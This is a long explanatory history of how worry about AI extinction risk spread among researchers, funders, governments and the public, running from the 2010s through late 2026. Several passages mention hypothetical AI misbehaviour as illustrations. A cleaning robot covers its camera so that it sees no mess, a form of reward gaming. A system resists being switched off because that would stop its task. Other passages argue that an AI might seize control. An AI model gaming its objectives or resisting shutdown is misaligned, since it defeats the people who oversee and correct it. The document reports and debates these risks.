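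Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 Bill Gates told an online audience that he agreed with Musk and some others and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. He recommended the book later that year. Both men knew a lot about technology, but neither was an AI researcher. Their opinions weren't fully independent, since Gates mentioned Musk when he gave his. In the two-step flow, both men belong to the first step, the media, and the researchers who discussed the book with colleagues belong to the second.

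### The meeting in Puerto Rico

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan to meet people who worried about the technology. The organisers kept journalists out and forbade anyone to share another person's remarks without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI conference*, 2015). Both rules made it easier for researchers to talk about a subject that colleagues might find embarrassing.

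The Future of Life Institute's meeting opened with talks on law and economics. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error machine learning, spoke about how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell spoke about its long-term future. Everyone then split into discussion groups on the beach. A post from soon afterwards, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, lists Musk, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich and all three founders of DeepMind among the attendees. Tallinn helped pay for the meeting, and a member of Bostrom's institute helped organise it.

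Afterwards the participants published an open letter, which thousands of people eventually signed. They asked for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and attached a list of suggested projects, many of them about ordinary problems such as checking that software works. The letter did not mention extinction. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook and later became a leading critic of warnings about extinction, was able to sign it. The signatures showed that many AI researchers favoured work on safety, which some people had not known, but they did not show how many accepted Bostrom's argument.

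The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported coverage of the letter in outlets including the BBC and *Popular Science*, along with Musk's gift of $10 million for research. About 300 teams applied for the money, and that summer 37 received a total of roughly $7 million. A grant lets young researchers work on safety without damaging their careers, whatever they believe about superintelligence, and that may have mattered more than another argument would have.

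### The author of the textbook

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which a large share of the world's AI students have learned the subject. The first edition, in 1995, included a section on what might happen if the field succeeded. The third, published at the end of 2009, discussed Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness into an AI from the start. Russell had therefore met the argument years before Bostrom's book, and had raised the underlying question before Yudkowsky wrote about it, so a history in which the concern simply passed from Yudkowsky to Bostrom to Russell is incomplete.

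Late in 2014, Russell described the problem in terms his colleagues used every day. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it sets, it will often push the others to extremes if doing so improves the objective even slightly. A taxi whose only objective is to reach the airport quickly will drive at its top speed, because nobody included the passenger's comfort or the safety of pedestrians in that objective. Russell used the term "value alignment problem" for the difficulty of writing down everything people care about. The problem doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and any engineer who has written an objective badly has seen a small version of it.

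That made Russell a translator as well as an endorser, and he was known for work in a more relevant field than Hawking or Rees. People could no longer say that nobody who understood AI was worried. But knowing how AI systems work doesn't make someone an expert on how societies will use them or how quickly they will improve, and Russell's textbook gave him much less of an advantage on those questions.

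### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2007, Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do a lot of good per dollar. He later led Open Philanthropy, which gives away most of the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. His opinion eventually determined where hundreds of millions of dollars went. He wrote down his views at several points, so readers can compare his later account with earlier documents.

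People from Yudkowsky's circle introduced him to the idea in 2007. He found it fascinating and could see the basic logic. In 2010, he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he would not recommend giving money to the Institute. He later explained that the most important fact about it was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that experts had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them. His independent impression was fairly favourable, but the experts' silence made his all-things-considered view less favourable.

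In May 2011 Tallinn tried to persuade Karnofsky by telephone. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of the call, which also included Dario Amodei, then a young scientist. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said that the bomb might look nothing like what they imagined, and that their attempts to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. When he asked how he could judge the Institute's staff, who had few technical achievements, Tallinn replied that he had programmed for most of his life and could vouch for them.

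The reputation that impressed Price did not persuade Karnofsky, who wanted results he could check, such as useful software. But he and Tallinn kept arguing by email, and each raised points that made the other think. Tallinn once thanked Karnofsky for a scenario he hadn't considered, and answered it the next day. Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later. Tallinn was an early investor, according to Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*.

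Karnofsky (2012) then set out his objections in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The one he cared about most rested on a distinction between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps shows the driver the best route and lets them decide what to do, while an agent would drive the route itself. Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent AI could run as a tool and would be much safer that way, and he found no clear explanation from the Institute of why this was wrong.

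He also argued that an AI built to pursue "Friendly" goals would probably cause a disaster. He put the chance above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could test such a system before relying on it. This was an objection to the Institute's plan, and if anything it made AI sound more dangerous. His third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on more specific events than it seemed to, including a sudden jump to AI far beyond human ability. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out not to matter.

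He also had complaints about the organisation. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. It had few impressive endorsements. The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had endorsed it, but they did not seem to him to be endorsing its actual arguments. He said better endorsements might change his mind. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never properly answered.

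In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that most of their colleagues weren't interested in the Institute's worries and that some avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. These colleagues didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the worries. By June 2014 he suspected that experts were silent because they hadn't looked into the question. *Superintelligence* came out the next month, and he watched for the devastating rebuttal he had always assumed someone had. None appeared, and reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that none existed.

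| Reason for doubt in 2012 | His view by 2016 | What he says changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant experts did not endorse the Institute's arguments | No established field had the relevant expertise, so the silence meant little | Talking to people in AI, the response to *Superintelligence*, Russell's agreement, Puerto Rico |
| AI could run as a safe tool | It might, but agents could turn out to be easier to build | Progress in training AI by trial and error, and in neural networks that are hard to inspect. No AI researcher seemed to use his argument |
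| The Institute was badly run | It had improved | The Institute's reforms |
| Even an AI with "Friendly" goals would probably cause disaster | No change reported | |

Karnofsky calls the first row the most important. Reputation had influenced him mainly through the absence of respected supporters, and he changed his mind when he decided that this absence had an innocent explanation. His reasoning is sensible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. If AI researchers had never thought about the question, their silence was no evidence against the danger, but their failure to refute a long book within six months was not much evidence for it either. People who were too busy to think of objections in 2012 may still have been too busy in 2014. The meeting in Puerto Rico was a better test because sceptics and believers spent several days together, although the believers had chosen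 the guests.

The second row has more to do with AI itself, because Karnofsky had a specific technical expectation and the field developed in a way that counted against it. But he dropped the argument partly because nobody else was making it.

The influence of personal contact is harder to assess. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and picked up some of the institute's ideas from him. He believed his social circle was a factor, but "a relatively minor one". People are not very good at judging this about themselves, though Karnofsky had at least been suspicious of his own sympathies early on. He had always enjoyed the way Yudkowsky's circle argued, and worried that he and they both gave too much weight to arguments in that style.

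By 2017 the friendships and the grants were hard to separate. When Karnofsky's foundation announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI that year, it disclosed that he lived with Amodei, who then worked there, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. The engagement can't explain Karnofsky's change of mind, which was complete by early 2015, but Amodei had taken part in the discussions since 2011 and had read a draft of the 2012 critique.

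Karnofsky also changed his mind about whom to trust. He decided to give less weight to a lack of expert endorsements and more to arguments that attracted attention in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. That community overlapped heavily with Yudkowsky's readers, so he would be more receptive to the next strange idea from the same people. This was a large change to base on one success, particularly as he said himself that it was "far from a settled case" whether the concern was right.

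In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that the subject would be a major priority that year. His foundation had already added money to Musk's research programme. In August 2016 it provided most of the initial funding, about $5.5 million, for a new centre at Berkeley under Russell, whose agreement had helped convince Karnofsky. Russell's views were well known before the grant, so the money did not cause them, but it made them more prominent. The next funder looking for a respected AI scientist with such concerns would find one with a large research centre.

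### A list of names and a joke about Mars

By 2015 sceptics were answering Hawking, Musk and Gates by pointing out that none of them worked on AI. That May, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a popular blog, replied with a list of AI researchers who had expressed concern, and quoted them. The list included Russell, Sutton and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders.

A list like this is a good answer to the claim that no real expert is worried. It can't show how common the worry is, because Alexander had looked for people who had it, and a sceptic could have listed unworried researchers just as quickly. The researchers on it also hadn't all reached their views independently. Legg, for example, had debated Yudkowsky in blog comments years earlier. Alexander also looked at what well-known sceptics recommended and found that both sides often wanted a few capable people to start on the problem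 and nobody to panic.

The most successful dismissal was a much shorter one by Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main neural-network project and was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In March 2015 he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Journalists and other researchers repeated the line for years.

Ng's joke contains a real argument, which is that work on a distant enough problem will probably be wasted because nobody knows what the problem will look like. Karnofsky had made the same point with his remark about designing Facebook, and he spent several years checking whether it held. Most people who repeated Ng's version had no need to check it, because it came from one of the best-known people in machine learning and got a laugh. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to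 move everybody to Mars without considering what they would breathe when they arrived. His reply was also a quip, but it identified the disagreement, which was that Ng assumed the danger would arrive long after the technology, while Russell assumed they would arrive together.

### Slow uptake among machine-learning researchers

For years, most people who built AI systems took little notice of these concerns. In 2018 Tallinn said that people could now discuss AI safety in public without being shunned, but that mass unemployment was still the strangest danger they could raise in respectable company.

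A change of vocabulary helped concern about AI spread. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which barely mentioned superintelligence. It described five problems that researchers could start testing straight away, with examples such as a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover its camera so that it could no longer see any mess. Amodei had complained in 2011 that the Institute's ideas were too vague to apply to real systems, and the 2016 paper he helped write presented a version that did apply.

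Some of the growth came from new arrivals rather than from older researchers changing their minds. According to a profile of Yudkowsky in DT Next, many young employees of Silicon Valley companies grew up reading his writing online. They resemble Tallinn more than Price, since they met the argument before any famous person recommended it to them. But they met it alongside thousands of Yudkowsky's other admirers, which is a different kind of strong influence.

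People who were already concerned kept changing their views. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, thought that over about three years they had become less gloomy, less confident that AI would arrive very soon, and worried about a wider range of dangers. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he doubted that new evidence could fully explain the change. Funding kept growing until late 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also brought down one of the field's largest funders.

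### The conversations that led nowhere

Every account of how the concern spread, including this one, relies mostly on people who ended up concerned. Price wrote about his taxi ride with Tallinn because he went on to found a research centre. A philosopher who shared a taxi with Tallinn and was not persuaded would have had no reason to write about it.

This makes each link look stronger than it was. Suppose Tallinn explained his worries to 200 influential people and four acted on them. (The numbers are invented, as nobody kept count.) A historian who interviewed only those four would conclude that he was extraordinarily persuasive, although 98% of his conversations had failed. The four might also have been the ones already inclined to agree, as Rees was. People who have changed their minds also tend to remember a turning point even when the change was gradual. Karnofsky is unusual because he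 published his doubts while he still had them.

A few failures are on record, usually because someone else wrote about them. The zoologist appears in Price's article, and the 2011 phone call is recorded because Karnofsky had a policy of publishing his conversations. In 2018 the reporter from *Popular Science* watched Tallinn at dinner in a Cambridge college, where an elderly graduate objected that an AI would need a body to take over the world. Tallinn replied that he could do plenty of damage from a basement with an internet connection. The reporter doesn't mention whether this convinced the man.

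## How did well-known AI scientists carry the concern to governments?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million users. Over the following year, concern about AI reached prime ministers and presidents, often through scientists who had helped build the technology. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds about the dangers of AI, but LeCun did not.

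### The March letter and the people who signed it

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. They listed dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".

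For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed, and 37 replied. A large majority of them did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter.

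The signatories who replied shared a belief that companies were developing AI too fast. Many signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, using their names much as Tallinn had used his "brand". One hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, so the proportions may be off, but the answers show that experts will sign a text they largely disagree with.

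### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton was worried about AI, but he did not sign the letter. He still worked for Google and did not want to criticise AI companies in public until he had left. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he also thought that stopping AI development might be rational but was unlikely, because companies and countries compete.

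Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023, and his warning was on the front page of the *New York Times* within days. In 2024 he told the University of Edinburgh that he had left because he was old and had used the occasion to warn people, though many had thought he resigned in protest. He focused on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction.

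Geoffrey Hinton says two discoveries changed his mind. One was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. The other came from his own research, which he described in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. He wanted to build AI that used much less electricity, so he tried to make it work more like the brain, which runs on about 12 watts. The result used less power but was less capable and passed on what it had learned much more slowly.

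A digital model stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers. Developers can run many identical copies, let each learn from different material, and then share what each copy learned with all the others. People can't copy the connections in their brains, so they have to explain things to each other in words. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, puts the speed of spoken language at 39 bits per second. At that speed it would take about 13,000 years to read out a model made of a trillion 16-bit numbers. (This overstates the gap, since much of what a model stores is redundant.)

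Hinton had believed for about fifty years that the brain would stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he said. He now thought AI might overtake people in five to twenty years.

These discoveries are evidence about how capable AI could become and how soon, but they don't show that a more capable AI would take control. Hinton bases that claim on the argument, familiar from Bostrom's book, that control is useful for almost any goal. It isn't known who first put this argument to him. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. Because of the new evidence, he no longer thought the worry could wait.

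Roger Grosse, a fellow professor at Toronto who also worked at Anthropic, urged Hinton to speak up. That helps explain why Hinton went public, but not why he became worried. He told the Nobel interviewer, "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say," and he had spent decades working on neural networks while most computer scientists thought them hopeless.

Hinton does give other people's opinions some weight. In 2024 he said that he thought the existential threat was above 50%, but that a figure of 10 to 20% took into account the opinions of everyone he knew. The first number is his independent impression and the second is his all-things-considered view. On this question, considering other people's opinions lowered his estimate.

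### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio had known for years the argument that people could lose control of AI. He had read and assessed a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its case, but he carried on with his work. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably be so unlike existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. Andrew Ng had made roughly the same argument when he compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

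When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then reasoned better, probably because of more computing power and more or better training rather than any basic change in design. This mattered a great deal to Bengio, who had spent years trying to add deliberate reasoning to neural networks and had argued in his papers that they lacked something they needed for it. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to between five and twenty years, with 90% confidence. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

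He signed the March letter during those months. He also credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, but the talk was in May, so it can't be why he signed. The two men had been colleagues for decades, though, and may well have talked privately before then.

Bengio's case is unusually informative because he met much the same argument twice. A careful book by a respected colleague had little effect on his work in 2019, but in 2023 he changed direction. The most obvious difference was that AI had improved. New systems probably did more to change both men's minds than either man did to persuade the other, although the evidence is mostly their own recollections. Bengio warns that people on both sides of the debate, including him, may have biases they haven't noticed.

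### Why one sentence gathers signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

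| | March letter | May statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Several hundred words | 22 words |
| Request | A pause of at least six months, new regulators, audits and much else | Make the risk of extinction a global priority |
| Signatures | More than 1,000 in March 2023, and 31,810 in the latest count | More than 350 on the first day |
| Leading AI companies | Few signers | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta |

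Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes him as saying that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message".

Simple arithmetic shows why he was right about length. If a letter makes ten claims and each researcher has an independent 80% chance of accepting each one, only about 11% of researchers will accept all ten, compared with 80% for a letter that makes a single claim. The real gap is smaller, because someone who accepts one claim is likely to accept the others and the MIT interviews show that people sign without accepting everything, but each extra claim still gives somebody a reason to refuse.

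But a signature on such a short statement reveals little. The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. They might also be thinking of different dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus or an AI that nobody can switch off. A reader can't tell from the list who had studied the arguments and who was deferring to Hinton.

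A signature does show that the signer was willing to be publicly associated with the word "extinction", which had until recently been embarrassing. Max Tegmark told Toronto Life that a year earlier "people would think you were insane". David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety at Toronto, had worried that his subject would hurt his students' job prospects. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. To that extent, the statement revealed existing opinions rather than changing them.

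The order of signing also affects how much evidence the 350 signatures provide. The Center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and from there it reached the AI companies, where some employees signed too. An employee who knew that the chief executive had signed took little risk by doing the same. The strength of the evidence depends partly on how many signers would have reached the same view without the others.

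The chief executives may also have had other motives. Warning that a product might end humanity also implies that it is very powerful, and strict rules can hurt smaller competitors more. But Dario Amodei, who signed as head of Anthropic, had discussed the danger with Karnofsky and Tallinn ten years before he had a company to promote.

### LeCun and the same prize

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed. He was as well qualified as Hinton and Bengio and had seen the same chatbots, but he thought their fear was misplaced. He told Toronto Life that AI systems would not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them", and that he saw no reason to.

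Hinton's argument requires only that a system have a task it couldn't finish if people switched it off, not that it have emotions. LeCun's stronger reply, made elsewhere, is that engineers choose a system's objectives and can build limits into them, improving safety step by step as they did with jet engines. Hinton and Bengio doubt that anyone knows how to make such limits hold in a system more intelligent than its designers. So the three men disagree about what engineers can do with systems that don't exist yet, a question outside the work that won them the Turing Award.

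A reporter asked Hinton whom an ordinary person should believe when three brilliant men disagreed, and he joked, "I would go for the supermajority." Two against one is a poor guide when the two have worked on the same ideas for decades, and deferring to Turing Award winners doesn't settle the question because there are winners on both sides.

People who have worked closely with Hinton also disagree about the danger. Nick Frosst was Hinton's first employee at Google's AI laboratory in Toronto and agrees with him about most things. But he thinks Hinton overestimates the speed of progress, and that large language models "don't have the potential to go rogue". Frosst bases this on his experience building such models at Cohere, a company he co-founded, which would suffer if customers feared its models. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who was then OpenAI's chief scientist, had also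 built such models, and he took the danger seriously enough to help lead a team working on it.

### Britain before the summit

Politicians were eager to hear from Hinton. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, talked with him over dinner for two and a half hours, and Toronto Life reports that the conversation partly informed a voluntary code of conduct for companies. Hinton had told a former colleague at Google that "the best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it," after the colleague warned him that predictions of disaster might overshadow his life's work.

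Hinton spoke to about a dozen of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's advisers in Downing Street. His only advice on record from the meeting is that they should consider a universal basic income, because AI would eliminate so many jobs. We therefore can't assume that officials who meet a worried scientist hear about that scientist's main worry. The advice is also a clear case of reputation transfer, since Hinton's work on neural networks doesn't make him an expert on welfare policy.

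The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic more directly influenced what the British government said. Sunak met all three on 24 May 2023, and their joint statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". This was six days before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. Later that month he appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, to chair a new £100 million taskforce. In April Hogarth had written a newspaper essay calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, another technology investor, and the diplomat Jonathan Black led the preparations for the summit.

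Hogarth was already worried when Sunak hired him, so the government knew what kind of advice it would get. There is no public record of who recommended him or which conversation persuaded Sunak. Sunak also wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, which gave him a reason to hold a summit whatever he thought about extinction.

Sunak publicly acknowledged one influence. In a speech on 26 October, he quoted in full the 22-word statement that the Center had shown to a few scientists five months earlier, and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. He added that some experts thought the danger would never arise, and he said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. The statement gave him words to use, though he may have been concerned already.

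At the summit on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That month Bengio was commissioned to lead the first "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, according to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*. This gave him an official role explaining the science to governments less than a year after he had changed his own mind. The report grew into the *International AI Safety Report*.

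### Washington and the funded fellows

American politicians heard from many of the same people. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei met President Biden, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". Hinton talked to Senator Bernie Sanders about penalties for AI disinformation. He also spoke to White House officials in July, but they told him that several companies had already accepted voluntary safety commitments, so that conversation can't have led to the commitments.

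Concern also reached Washington through less famous people. In the autumn of 2023 Brendan Bordelon, a reporter at *Politico*, reported that Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's foundation, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In a later article, which VentureBeat quotes, he described "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism who were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. A biosecurity researcher who didn't want to be named told him it was "an epic infiltration".

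Open Philanthropy and Horizon describe the fellowships as a way to bring people who understand new technology into a government that has too few of them. Outside groups have also long paid for congressional staff. Scientific societies, for example, have funded fellows in Congress since the 1970s. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, objected to Bordelon's account for a different reason, telling VentureBeat that defence officials had worked on AI long before effective altruists arrived and that anyone who thought officials were "somehow being duped" was wrong. Beall was defending his own record and by then ran a company that tested AI for the government, though the company had taken no money from philanthropists.

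The grants show that the funder had access, but "dominating" is a much stronger claim. People who apply for an AI fellowship are often already worried about AI, and offices that want an AI fellow are often already interested in it. The Yahoo study had the same problem, because users and their friends were similar before anyone adopted anything. A good test would compare offices that had a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one. Without that comparison, the fellows' effect on legislation is unknown.

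### Scientists and the Communist Party's journal in China

Three Chinese researchers signed the May 2023 statement, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). One was Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who was president of Baidu when Andrew Ng, its chief scientist, made his joke about Mars. Another was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

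Shortly before the British summit, Zhang, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao brought Chinese and Western scientists together at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of five International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao, also at Tsinghua, had won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. One aim of the meeting was to inform talks between governments, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. At the third dialogue, in Venice in 2024, participants called AI safety a "global public good", according to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Hinton among the signatories of the Venice statement and the one from the second dialogue, in Beijing.

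The most recent dialogue, in London in 2026, was mainly about nearer-term dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a warning that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. The signers treated loss of control as a more distant challenge. Because the same scientists keep meeting and drafting statements together, Chinese and Western warnings may be less independent than they look.

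Xue Lan, who directs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua and advises the Chinese government, is closer to policy. He and Zeng spoke with Tegmark at an event on existential risk that Senator Sanders chaired in the United States. According to Tsinghua University, the speakers agreed that losing control of advanced AI was a plausible outcome. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes both men. Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Xue complained that international agreements on AI were "fragmented", but someone could think that without fearing extinction. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was looking for promising statements, so its collection, like Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers, can show that such people exist in China but not how common they are.

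On 16 November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that the essay may be read as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

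There is too little evidence to trace the essay to Yao and Zhang, or to I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The Chinese phrase is ambiguous, and some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst". Yao has standing with the leadership, since Xi Jinping wrote to him in 2024 to praise his teaching and research, but no public evidence connects him or the dialogues to the essay.

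Other explanations are at least as plausible. Chinese companies were openly discussing AI that improves itself, and one of them, Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". In September, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reported that warnings from researchers at Anthropic had attracted attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

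### President Trump, from "hoax" to guardrails

On 10 September 2026, days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, reporters asked President Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that Trump's worry was losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) was published three days later. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

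Constantin also reports that Hinton, by now a Nobel laureate, had told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years at 10%. This had no visible effect on Trump that month.

By early November, Trump sounded different, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. But on the day of the meeting, Trump also told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

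Trump had changed his position on guardrails, but he had not said he believed AI might cause extinction. Keeping a human involved in military decisions is a sensible precaution even for someone who finds the idea of extinction absurd. He was still concerned about China, which had been a reason to keep going with AI in September and limited how many guardrails he would accept in November.

It is not known why he moved. His advisers, the approaching summit with Xi and public opinion before the midterm elections could all have influenced him, and he has not credited any scientist. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little about what the two leaders agreed.

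## Whom has the public believed, and whom has it distrusted?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning two days before reporters asked President Trump about human extinction. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of him, but his warning spread much further online than those of better-known researchers who had left AI companies before him. The arguments that followed were largely about whether he and people like him should be believed.

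### A resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September 2026, Coxon published seven posts on X. He wrote that he had resigned that day after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes another of the posts, in which he said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives tried to sound sensible in the press, but he heard the same people express fear in private.

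Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. His work made models more capable and did not involve safety research, but colleagues who did study safety replied within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

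By Thursday Paul Christiano had joined them. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei and others in 2016, and later headed safety at the US government's centre for AI standards. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

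The press reacted just as quickly. Coxon had his own Wikipedia article by Wednesday (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". By Thursday evening the first post had passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). X can count the same person more than once, so fewer than 150 million people saw the post, and nobody knows how many of them believed it.

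Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, drew 6.1 million views when he left in May 2024 with a similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike was much more senior, so the speaker's reputation can't explain the difference.

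In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) credits the replies. Colleagues had mostly stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time a senior safety researcher confirmed the story and gave a figure. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

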